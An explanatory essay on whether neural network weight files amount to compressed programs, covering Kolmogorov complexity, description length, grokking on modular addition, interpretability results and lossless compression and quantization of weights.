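# Neural network weights as a compressed description of what a model can do

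## Weight files, programs and description length

A neural network is a computer model that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers then save the weights in a file, and anyone who has that file and knows the network's layout can run the model. Everything a language model can do, from translating Portuguese to fixing a bug, depends on those numbers.

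Many researchers describe the weight file as a compressed program for everything the model can do. In their view, training resembles a search for short programs that explain the training data, and the size of the file gives at least a rough idea of the resulting program's complexity. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes a version of this view as a hypothesis.

On the rival view, the size of a weight file is mostly an accident of format and training. Engineers choose the number of weights before training starts, to suit their hardware and budget, and they choose the number format for similar reasons. Neither choice measures what the network learns. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, point out that trained networks can often be compressed a great deal, so their true complexity can be much smaller than a parameter count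 suggests. But "true complexity" has to be defined before it can be compared with a file size.

### What the file contains

A weight file contains very little besides numbers. In *safetensors*, a common format from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, the first 8 bytes give the length of a plain-text header. The header lists each table of weights' name, number type, shape, and where its data begin and end. The rest of the file is the numbers, packed end to end. Hugging Face deliberately kept code out of the format, which it built to replace Python's older "pickle" files, because those can run arbitrary code when someone opens them.

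A weight file does nothing without an interpreter, a program that reads the numbers and carries out the network's arithmetic. The interpreter can be very short. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) presents one for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About 1,000 of the 3,000 bytes do matrix arithmetic, and another 900 define the network's layers and how they connect. The rest load files and convert text to and from tokens, the word pieces that the model works with. The program reads the weights from disk as a flat sequence of 32-bit numbers and needs a separate file for the model's vocabulary.

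Our running example is a language model with 8 billion weights, each stored in BF16, a common 16-bit number format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The file is 8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits, or 16 GB. Willison, in *13 items tagged “andrejkarpathy”*, reports the same calculation from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. A 3,000-byte interpreter is about one five-millionth the size of the 16 GB file. Even with a megabyte added for the vocabulary, the weights would make up more than 99.99% of the total.

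The 16 GB figure can change while the model stays the same. Saving every weight as a 32-bit number, with sixteen zeros added at the end, doubles the file to 32 GB without changing any weight's value. A file of 8 billion 16-bit zeros also takes 16 GB, and it computes nothing of interest. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) notes that a parameter count can also overstate or understate the information in a model, because a real number can in principle hold any amount of information and different models use different numbers of digits.

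### Kolmogorov complexity

A better measure would ask what it takes to produce an object, and ignore how somebody happened to store it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at such a measure, which now carries Kolmogorov's name. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that outputs x and then stops:

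K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

The string "01" repeated half a million times is a million binary digits long, but an 18-character (144-bit) Python program, `print("01"*500000)`, outputs it. A record of a million fair coin tosses has the same length, but its shortest program is almost certainly about a million bits long and consists of little more than the tosses and an instruction to print them. This is because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a counting argument to show that a random string has a less than 2^(−c) chance of having a program at least c bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore be shortened by 10 bits or more.

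The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when it can read y as an input. The bits of y are not counted. Suppose x is the coin-toss string with every 0 and 1 swapped. Without any input, the shortest program for x is about a million bits long. If the program can read the original tosses, it needs only the few dozen characters it takes to say "swap the digits". If it can read only the repetitive string, it still needs about a million bits, because that string doesn't help it produce x. Any claim about the complexity of a network therefore depends on what the program is given. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses K(h|A), the complexity of a trained network h given its architecture A, so the length of the interpreter isn't counted.

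No program can compute K for every string. Suppose somebody wrote one, and it was 10 million bits long. A slightly longer program could call it on every possible string in turn, stop at the first one with a complexity above 20 million bits, and print that string. This is a contradiction, because a program of little more than 10 million bits would then print a string that no program under 20 million bits can print. Trying all the short programs doesn't work either, since some run forever and there is no general way to tell which.

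Upper bounds, however, are easy to find. Compressing a file shows that K is at most the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. The size of the raw file is also an upper bound, though a loose one. Marking where the description ends adds a little to the total. In Wilson's formula, it adds twice the logarithm of the length, or about 74 bits for the 128 billion bits of the running example.

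Lower bounds are another matter. Chaitin proved that any given formal system has a limit L beyond which it cannot prove, of any specific string, that its complexity exceeds L. This holds even though nearly all long strings do exceed it. Finzi and colleagues put L at often no more than a few thousand on typical machines. So nobody will ever prove that a particular 16 GB weight file is incompressible. (Counting arguments can still show that most members of a large family of files need many bits. They just can't say which ones.)

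The smallest file that any available compressor can produce may be far longer than K. The random-number generator in JAX, a software library for numerical computing, works by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key called the seed. If the encryption is sound, no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish its output from coin tosses. Yet K of that output is at most the length of the generator plus the seed, however long the output is. Networks usually start training with weights from a generator of this kind, so an untrained copy of the running example would look like gigabytes of noise to any compression program, even though a few thousand bytes of code could reproduce it.

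The value of K also depends on the choice of universal computer, but only up to a constant. A program for one machine can run on another with the help of an interpreter, so the two values of K differ by no more than the length of an interpreter, whatever the string. Carlini's program illustrates the size of such a constant, since it takes only 3,000 bytes, or 24,000 bits, to make a C compiler accept GPT-2 weight files as programs. That is negligible compared with 128 billion bits. But it is far longer than a 500-bit string, so a statement about K for such a short string means little unless the machine is specified. Shaw and colleagues give the same warning about their own theorems, in which an additive constant becomes negligible only as the dataset grows more complex.

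The mathematics allows a universal computer that has the 16 GB file built in and outputs it on a one-bit command. The theorem still holds, because the constant for translating to an ordinary computer is then up to 16 GB. In practice, calling the constant negligible assumes that nobody designed the computer around a particular file.

### Description length, prediction and the two-part code

Since K is out of reach, researchers work with description length, the number of bits an object takes under some stated code. A usable code needs codewords that a receiver can tell apart, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. The lengths ℓ(f) of the codewords must then satisfy the Kraft condition:

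Σ 2^(−ℓ(f)) ≤ 1

A 1-bit codeword uses half of the total that the Kraft condition allows, and a 10-bit codeword uses about a thousandth, so a code can give some objects short descriptions only by giving others long ones. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a complexity measure by the Kraft condition and gives parameter count as one example: at b bits per parameter, description length is proportional to b times the number of parameters. Under that code, every possible weight file for the running example has the same length, 128 billion bits, whether it holds a trained model, noise or zeros. A better code would use fewer bits for the kinds of files that training tends to produce.

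The same budget links compression to prediction. A codeword of length ℓ takes up a share 2^(−ℓ) of the budget, so it makes sense to give an event of probability p a codeword of length −log₂ p. An event with probability 1/2 gets a 1-bit codeword, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a 10-bit codeword.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities are enough to compress text. The sender and the receiver must both have the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, then divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities. The sender transmits a binary number that lies inside this interval, which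 takes −log₂ of the width in bits, plus at most a couple of bits for the whole message. The receiver uses the model to make the same divisions, checks which piece contains the number at each step, and recovers the text exactly.

If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, encoding them would take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so without any predictions the same three would take about 47 bits. The loss that developers minimize when they train a language model is the average number of bits per token (usually calculated with natural logarithms, which only changes the unit), so training a model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text.

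This accounting leaves out the model, which the receiver had from the start. A two-part code puts it back on the bill. The sender first transmits a model H, then the data x encoded with that model, and picks whichever model makes the total shortest:

L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x|H) ]

*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces this code to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen that started the minimum description length principle. The principle holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. The formula does not specify how to measure L(H). Shaw and colleagues write it as −log₂ α(H), where α is a probability distribution over models that sender and receiver agree on in advance, and they stress that α can be chosen very freely. One choice of α gives the raw file size, and others give much smaller numbers for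 the same network.

In the running example, the first part of the description is the raw weights, which take up 128 billion bits. If the model saved 4 bits per token compared with an ordinary compression program, it would have to encode 32 billion tokens to offset the size of the weights. For a single book, sending the model would take far more bits than it saved.

The best model in a two-part code depends on how much data there is. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to state and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per example, while a subtle rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The crude rule gives the shorter total up to 2,250 examples, and the subtle rule does after that. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that neural networks behave in much this way: with little data they rely on simple shortcuts, and they take up more complex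 features once those features save more bits than they take to describe. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features their networks picked changed with the amount of data in the same way as those of an ideal two-part compressor. This gives some support to the idea of training as compression, but it concerns the complexity of what a network learned, not its raw file size.

### Four things a description could describe

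The complexity of a model can mean the complexity of its exact weight file, the function it computes, its behaviour within some tolerance, or the process that produced it. These values can differ enormously.

The exact file, w, is the most demanding target because a description of it has to reproduce every bit, including the seventh fraction bit of a weight that hardly affects the model's output. For the running example, K(w) is at most 128 billion bits plus a constant, and any lossless compression of the file lowers that bound.

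The function f is the complete table of inputs and their outputs. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f by any method, and it can't exceed K(w) by more than the length of the interpreter. It can be far lower. If the last layer of a network contains only zeros, the output is the same for every input, and a one-line program computes it even if the other 8 billion weights are pure noise. Ordinary networks have milder redundancy. Reordering the hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, gives a different file that computes an identical function in exact arithmetic. With 10,000 hidden units, the choice of order accounts for about 118,000 bits. Over 32 such layers that makes nearly 4 million bits, or about 0.003% of the file, so if the function is much simpler than the file, most of the difference must come from other sources.

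Ruffini (2016), in *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity*, turns this comparison into a ratio for networks that sort images into two classes. The ratio, called the network's efficiency, is the complexity of the network's function divided by the length of the shortest program that specifies its architecture and weights. Dead-end or disconnected units lower it. The ratio runs from 0 to 1, and the disagreement over weight files can be stated in terms of it. People who see a weight file as a compressed program expect a value well above 0, while people who see an accident of format expect one close to 0. Nobody can calculate the ratio directly, because both the complexity and the program length are uncomputable.

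Most users care about behaviour within a tolerance, and few would notice if the model's probabilities shifted in the fourth decimal place. The relevant length is then that of the shortest program whose outputs stay close enough to the original's. It is never more than K(f), because a program that computes f exactly also qualifies. How much lower it goes depends on what "close enough" means and on which inputs count. A model that has to match the original only on everyday English could be much smaller than one that must also match it on Basque poetry and computer code. A figure for this kind of complexity is meaningless without the tolerance, so a claim that a network compresses to a tenth of its size should include what was allowed to change.

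The training process that produced the file also describes it. Training code, data and a random seed together determine the weights, at least if the hardware performs its additions in a reproducible order. For a language model, the data run to terabytes, so this description is much longer than the 16 GB file. But someone who already has the data needs little more to reconstruct the file, because K(w|data) is at most the length of the training code plus the seed, and perhaps a log of the order in which the data arrived. Codes that transmit the training process instead of the weights can therefore be far shorter than the raw file. Finzi and colleagues warn that the size of the stored weights can greatly overstate the information in them, especially for large models trained on relatively little data.

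The most awkward example for K that Finzi and colleagues give is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the rules and from games against itself, with no human data. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so K of the finished weights is tiny. Yet the network is large and plays at a superhuman level, and Finzi and colleagues think that a theory on which it has learned almost nothing is missing something. K doesn't account for computing time. A few lines of code that search every possible continuation would play perfect Go, but choosing the opening move would take longer than the remaining life of the sun. AlphaZero's weights may therefore partly hold the results of computation that would take far too long to repeat at every move. To capture this, Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract.

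## Is a trained network a program?

In one sense, every network is a program. Carlini's 3,000 bytes of C can run GPT-2's weights, but the same code would also run a file of random numbers. This sense applies equally to a trained model and to noise, so it tells us very little about the model. The stronger claim is that training finds short algorithms built from reusable parts, and that these algorithms are why a network does well on inputs that weren't in its training data.

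### The program-synthesis view

Zach Furman argued for the stronger claim in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026). Program synthesis usually means generating programs automatically from examples or specifications. Furman's hypothesis is that training a neural network does something similar, with a preference for simple programs. The theoretical model is an ideal learner that Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer could carry out that procedure, so if Furman is right, training must get similar results with far less computation. Furman doesn't claim to have originated the idea, and describes it as common among researchers at the leading AI companies.

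A commenter on the essay objected that all networks with the same layout and number format have the same length as programs, so "finding short programs" must mean "finding simple functions". In reply, Furman placed an "effective program" between the weights and the function, and compared a network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer can configure into many different circuits. Every configuration file for a given chip has the same length, but one might set up a small adder and leave most of the chip idle, while another uses all of it. Similarly, a large network with many dead or redundant units could be running a small effective program.

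The effective program is different from the shortest program for the function, K(f), which can use any method. Two networks can give identical answers by different methods, and further training can change them in different ways, because training can only adjust the weights each network already has.

Furman defines computation as building complex operations from simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that took 64 bits at once could be a table with 2^64 rows, which could store any answers without any internal structure. A logic gate with two inputs needs only four rows. Every network's arithmetic trivially meets this definition, since it consists of adding and multiplying two numbers at a time. The hypothesis is that the learned weights add a further layer of structure, much as the engineer's configuration does on the chip. Furman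 concedes that nobody has yet defined this layer mathematically. Weights can change smoothly from one effective program to another, with no obvious point at which the first becomes the second. Until someone defines this layer, the length of an effective program has no agreed value.

### A network that learned to add

The clearest example of a network that learned an algorithm comes from modular addition, which works like a clock. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on arithmetic modulo 97 and discovered that they learn in an odd way. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out its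 algorithm. Furman's essay attributes the modulo-113 network to the 2022 paper.

Power and colleagues trained networks on some of the possible equations, representing each number as an arbitrary symbol that gave no hint of its meaning. In one run on division, they trained a network on half of the equations. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to get the other half right. They named this delayed learning "grokking". When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition, the numbers formed a circle.

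Nanda and colleagues explained the circle. They trained their network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The trained network adds a and b in three steps.

The network starts by turning each number into an angle. The number a gets the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle k times. The network represents this angle by its sine and cosine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It does this for five frequencies at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

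The middle of the network then adds the angles. Writing w for 2πk/113, it computes

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

These are the standard trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.

The network gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies. For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so all five cosines equal 1 and the sum is 5. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, with k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998 out of 1, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about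 1.4 out of 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

They also followed the network through training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorized the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 the trigonometric algorithm developed, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. From then until about pass 14,000 the network lost its memorized answers, and performance on new pairs rose sharply as the sum of the squared weights, a crude measure of complexity, fell sharply. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps pulling weights towards zero, caused the switch from memorization to the algorithm. Both solutions fit the training data, but the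 trigonometric one needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never made the switch. So training favored a simpler solution, but in this case because of a setting the researchers had chosen.

The example counts against the idea that file size measures the program. The layout that Nanda and colleagues describe has about 227,000 weights, which take up 3.6 million bits at 16 bits each. A plain table of all 12,769 answers, at 7 bits each, takes up about 89,000 bits, and the Python expression `(a+b)%113`, which computes the same answers, takes up 72. The network learned a real algorithm, but its file is still about 40 times as long as the lookup table.

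Other networks solve the same problem with variations on this method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) lists earlier findings that simple one-layer networks use every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulus 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. It also lists a finding that changing the training settings changes the circuit. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. Training therefore seems to produce one of a family of related programs for this task, depending on details unrelated to addition, such as the architecture and training settings.

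### Reading algorithms out of larger networks

Chris Olah and colleagues had already seen something similar in 2020 in InceptionV1, a practical network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. As Furman recounts, they found a unit that detects cars and traced its connections back to units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Those units take input from simpler ones for shapes and edges, and the same edge detectors also help to recognize faces and buildings. This reuse makes the network look like a program with shared subroutines. Researchers have since tried to extract such structure from transformers automatically.

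*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) turns small transformers into code in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method first translates the network into an equivalent program, which can be extremely long, and then deletes every part that makes little difference to the answers. Two networks that had learned to find the most frequent character in a string were first translated into programs of 56 lines and 16,201,616 lines. Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line versions, which count each character and pick the one with the highest count.

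The method succeeded if the recovered program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. It succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some network could handle longer strings than it had trained on, and on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow simple rules) that met the same condition. It failed on the networks that couldn't handle longer strings. This fits the idea that networks generalize when they have learned a short program, although counting lines of code can understate a program's length, since a single line can contain a large table of numbers.

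Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program of this kind, because its training data are so varied. But it might contain small ones. Their program for copying a string finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed it. Other researchers have found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in full-sized language models.

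Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a small language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each table of weights as a sum of very simple tables, each of which responds to one pattern in the incoming numbers and adds one pattern to the outgoing ones. They searched for a split in which each token needs as few of these pieces as possible. With only this requirement, the method could create a separate piece for every training example, which would amount to a giant lookup table. So they also required the output to stay nearly the same when an adversary removes the unneeded pieces in the most damaging combination it can find.

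The result was about 10,000 active pieces, and processing an average token takes 205 of them. Some pieces form recognizable algorithms. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a 55% probability. One layer carries information about the open bracket forward to the current position, and the next layer uses it to search back for the bracket and identify its type. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed two pieces near the output, the probability fell to 5%, and some of the lost probability went to other closing marks, such as ")".

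The method gives a much shorter description of each single prediction, but not clearly of the model as a whole. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the table it belongs to, so the full set takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the tables it replaces contain about 28 million. The 205 pieces for one token take fewer than 800,000 numbers, or under 3% of those tables. The method also loses accuracy, since with only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure a proxy, because a short list of the weights in use is not the same as a short description of the computation. The running example is also about 120 times as large as their model.

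Networks are far easier to read when their weights are chosen deliberately. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI models chose the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Two of the resulting networks played well. OpenAI's Astra had set only 4% of the weights in one, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had set 6% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol then translated Astra's network into Python by studying the weights, without running the network, and the code matched it in every game state. A network that learned the game by ordinary training used nearly all of its weights, which were typically more than a hundred times smaller than the chosen ones. So weights can hold a short, readable program, but training doesn't arrange them that way.

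### What universal approximation leaves out

A common argument for the power of neural networks relies on the universal approximation theorem. It states that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But the number of units needed can be very large. The standard constructions are in effect lookup tables, which divide the input space into small regions and store a value for each. With ten divisions per input, a function of three inputs needs 1,000 regions, and a function of 100 inputs needs 10^100.

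Better designs can't avoid this problem if they have to work for every function. In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved a lower bound for a broad class of approximation methods. To reach an error of ε on all functions with d inputs and smoothness r, the number of parameters n must satisfy, up to a constant factor,

n ≥ ε^(−d/r)

With r = 1 and an error of 0.1, ten inputs require about 10 billion parameters, more than the running example has. An image with a million pixels would require more parameters than any computer could store.

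The theorem covers functions with no short description, and the networks it guarantees for them are as long as the tables they reproduce, so it proves nothing about short programs. A more relevant result is that a network can carry out any circuit of simple logic gates with a number of units that grows only polynomially with the number of gates. Compact programs therefore fit into compact networks. Furman argues that because real networks can handle images, the functions they learn must have some special structure, and that this structure consists of simple steps built on one another. The lower bound supports the first claim. The second is a conjecture, although mathematicians have found many functions that deep networks can compute with few units and shallow networks only with exponentially many, and these functions tend to have a step-by-step form.

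Training may never find a short program, even if one exists and fits in the network. The networks of Power and colleagues never learned to compute x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the training budget, even with 95% of the equations as training data, though the formula is only a few characters longer than the one for addition. In a reply to a comment, Furman gave the more general example of pseudorandom functions, such as the encryption behind JAX's random numbers. Somebody could write a short program for such a function into a network's weights by hand, but training can't find it in a reasonable time, because a method that did could also break codes that cryptographers believe to be secure. At most, then, training favours short programs that it can reach by small improvements.

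### Messy networks, heuristics and loops

Complete results like the one for modular addition are very rare, as Furman admits, and work on real language models usually explains only a small part of the network. Furman answers with an analogy to a microprocessor. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran old Atari games. They could disable single transistors and see which games stopped working, but this revealed little about how the chip processed information. The chip was still running programs, but they were studying it at the wrong level.

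The analogy shows that failing to find a program doesn't prove there isn't one. But engineers designed that chip to run programs, whereas people disagree about whether trained networks do. If supporters can blame every messy result on the tools, the hypothesis becomes hard to test. The hypothesis would be more convincing if some networks had looked messy until somebody found the right tool.

Modular multiplication is such a case. Researchers who analysed a network trained on it with the tools that had worked for addition found a jumble of frequencies and no clear algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from the analysis. For any prime modulus, all the numbers except 0 are powers of a single number, so multiplying them amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent reveals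 that the network uses a tidy version of the addition algorithm. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the two tasks are the same once the symbols are renamed, so there was good reason to expect a hidden program here.

Some of the mess is probably real, though. A model can get by on heuristics, rules that each work in some cases, without having any general procedure. Researchers have described some language models as doing arithmetic this way: some units narrow the answer to a range, others respond to features such as its last digit, and the right answer usually collects the most support. Huang and colleagues suspect something similar in the networks that their method couldn't turn into code. A set of heuristics is still a program, as a defender of the program-synthesis view can point out, but it is a long one, because every rule adds to its length. A model made of millions of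 narrow rules would be more like a lookup table than like the addition network.

Another objection is that a single pass through a network can't loop. An ordinary program can repeat a step until the job is finished, but a network has a fixed number of layers, whatever the input. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that one pass of a transformer with limited numerical precision is equivalent to a loop-free formula in a logic based on majority votes. A commenter raised a related problem with Furman's definition of computation: a single circuit of logic gates takes inputs of one fixed size, so it can't do everything a computer can. Furman agreed that matching a computer requires an infinite family of circuits, one for each input size, and a rule for generating them.

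Language models get around the limit by generating text. Each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text serves as memory for intermediate results. If the running example has 32 layers, a single pass performs 32 layers of computation in sequence, and generating 1,000 tokens of written working allows up to 32,000. The loop that repeats the passes takes only a few lines of code in the interpreter.

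## Compressing the weight file, with and without loss

Compressing a language model's weight file gives an upper bound on the length of the program inside the model, which nobody can yet measure. Lossless compression preserves every bit, so its bound applies to the exact file. Lossy compression only has to preserve the model's behaviour within some tolerance, and can make the file much smaller.

### What exact compression removes

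A weight in BF16 has the value

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128)

The exponent places the weight between two neighbouring powers of two, and the fraction specifies one of 128 evenly spaced points in that range. For example, 0.01171875 equals 1.5 × 2^(−7), so its exponent field holds 120 and its fraction field holds 64.

A field can shrink if some of its values are much more common than others. If p(x) is the share of weights with the value x, and each value gets its ideal codeword of −log₂ p(x) bits, the average length is the field's entropy:

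H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If all 256 values of an 8-bit field were equally common, its entropy would be 8 bits, and coding the values one by one would save nothing. If the field held only two values, each half the time, its entropy would be 1 bit.

Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the entropy of the sign, exponent and fraction fields in recent language models. The sign and fraction had entropies close to their full 1 and 7 bits, so they are nearly incompressible. The exponent had an entropy of about 2.6 bits out of 8, and only about 40 of its 256 possible values occurred. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ZIPSERV* that the seven most common exponents cover 96.4% of the weights in Llama-3-8B.

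DFloat11, which Zhang and colleagues built on this, keeps the sign and fraction unchanged and gives common exponents short codewords. In theory that takes 8 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight, or 66% of the original size. In practice each codeword must be a whole number of bits long and the decoder needs extra tables, so the total is about 11 bits, or 70%. An 8-billion-weight model shrank from 16.06 GB to 11.23 GB, and its outputs stayed identical to the last bit. The 16 GB file of the running example would therefore shrink to about 11.2 GB, or 90 billion bits.

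A more sophisticated compressor might use patterns between weights. Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *NeuralZip* by coding neighbouring exponents in groups. Coding them in pairs saved 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent, depending on the model, and coding them in groups of four saved at most 0.429 bits. A saving of 0.429 bits per exponent would take only about 0.4 GB off the running example.

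### Noise compresses just as well

Random numbers shrink by about the same amount as trained weights, so the shrinkage doesn't show that the compressor has found structure in the weights. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated the entropy of numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and rounded to BF16. The exponent has an entropy of 2.545 bits, and the full 16-bit number has 10.464. Eight billion such numbers would at best compress to about 10.5 GB, slightly less than the 10.6 GB for a trained model.

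This happens because each exponent covers the range between two neighboring powers of two. In a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 30% of numbers have a size between 1/2 and 1, another 27% lie between 1 and 2, and 19% lie between 1/4 and 1/2. Sizes above 4 almost never occur, and below 1/4 each range holds about half as many numbers as the one above it. Seven exponents therefore cover 97.5% of the numbers, much as they do in Llama-3-8B. Making the curve wider or narrower shifts all the exponents together and hardly changes their entropy. BF16 has 8 exponent bits so that it can cover about the same range as 32-bit numbers, but weights use only a tiny part of that range.

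Putting all 8 billion weights in a random order would make the model produce gibberish, but DFloat11 would still compress the file to the same size, because the lengths of its codewords depend only on how often each exponent occurs.

Zhu and colleagues also compressed the weights of a small language model, with 162 million parameters, during its training. From step 2 to the last step, number 3,350, the weights shrank by the same factor of 1.438. A model has learned next to nothing after two steps, so the saving can't come from what it learned later. It's a coarse test, though, because the method reserves 3.125 bits for each exponent and can't get beyond 1.438 however regular the weights are. (At the very start the factor was only 1.22, possibly because some weights began at exactly zero, which suits this code badly.)

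Some researchers think training causes the low entropy of the exponents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*, call the clustering of exponents a statistical law of trained models. They argue that random noise in training gives the weights a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are more common than in a bell curve, and that this keeps the entropy low. Bravo and colleagues suspect the cause is the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights. The Gaussian result shows that neither explanation is needed for the main effect, and heavy tails seem to raise the entropy. Zhu and colleagues calculate exponent entropies of 2.83 and 2.89 bits for two heavier-tailed distributions, compared with 2.545 for the bell curve. If training does affect the exponents, it probably makes the file slightly harder to compress.

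The saving also depends on the format. Yang and colleagues saved only 9.8% to 14.8% on language models stored in 8-bit floating point. So lossless compression mostly measures how much space a number format wastes. It can't show whether the remaining 11 GB is random, since an ordinary compressor would also fail to shrink JAX's random numbers.

### The order of the hidden units

The exact file also records the order of the hidden units, which doesn't affect the function the network computes. A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders, so recording the order takes log₂(n!) bits.

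The large layers in Llama-3-8B have 14,336 hidden units each. Stirling's approximation for the number of orders gives

log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − n log₂ e + ½ log₂(2πn)

With n = 14,336, the three terms are about 197,942, 20,683 and 8, so the result is about 177,000 bits, or 22 kB per layer. A sender could encode a 22 kB picture in the order of a layer's units, and the model would work exactly as before.

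Over 32 layers the saving is about 0.7 MB, or 0.004% of the 16 GB file. Other exact symmetries save similarly little. In some networks, doubling all the weights that lead into a hidden unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the function unchanged. The running example would have 458,752 such units, and even if this symmetry saved 8 bits for each, the total would be less than half a megabyte.

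Neither entropy coding nor symmetry gets the file much below 11 GB, and 7 GB of that is fraction bits. The only way to find out which of these bits matter is to change them and test the model.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it. In a typical 4-bit scheme, each group of 64 weights shares a scale, and the file stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.021, the scale is 0.021/7 = 0.003. A weight of 0.013 is then stored as 4, which the interpreter converts to 4 × 0.003 = 0.012. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds 0.25 bits per weight, so the running example would take 4.25 GB. The coarsest common version, ternary, allows only −1, 0 and 1, and needs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per weight plus the scales.

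Simple rounding treats an error in one weight as no worse than the same error in another. Better methods, such as the widely used GPTQ, try to keep the outputs of each layer the same on some sample text, known as calibration data. If W is a table of weights, Ŵ is the rounded table and X holds the inputs that the sample text produces, they try to minimize

‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

GPTQ rounds a table of weights one column at a time and adjusts the columns that are still unrounded to make up for the error. Training the model with rounded weights from the start takes more compute, but it lets the model adapt to them.

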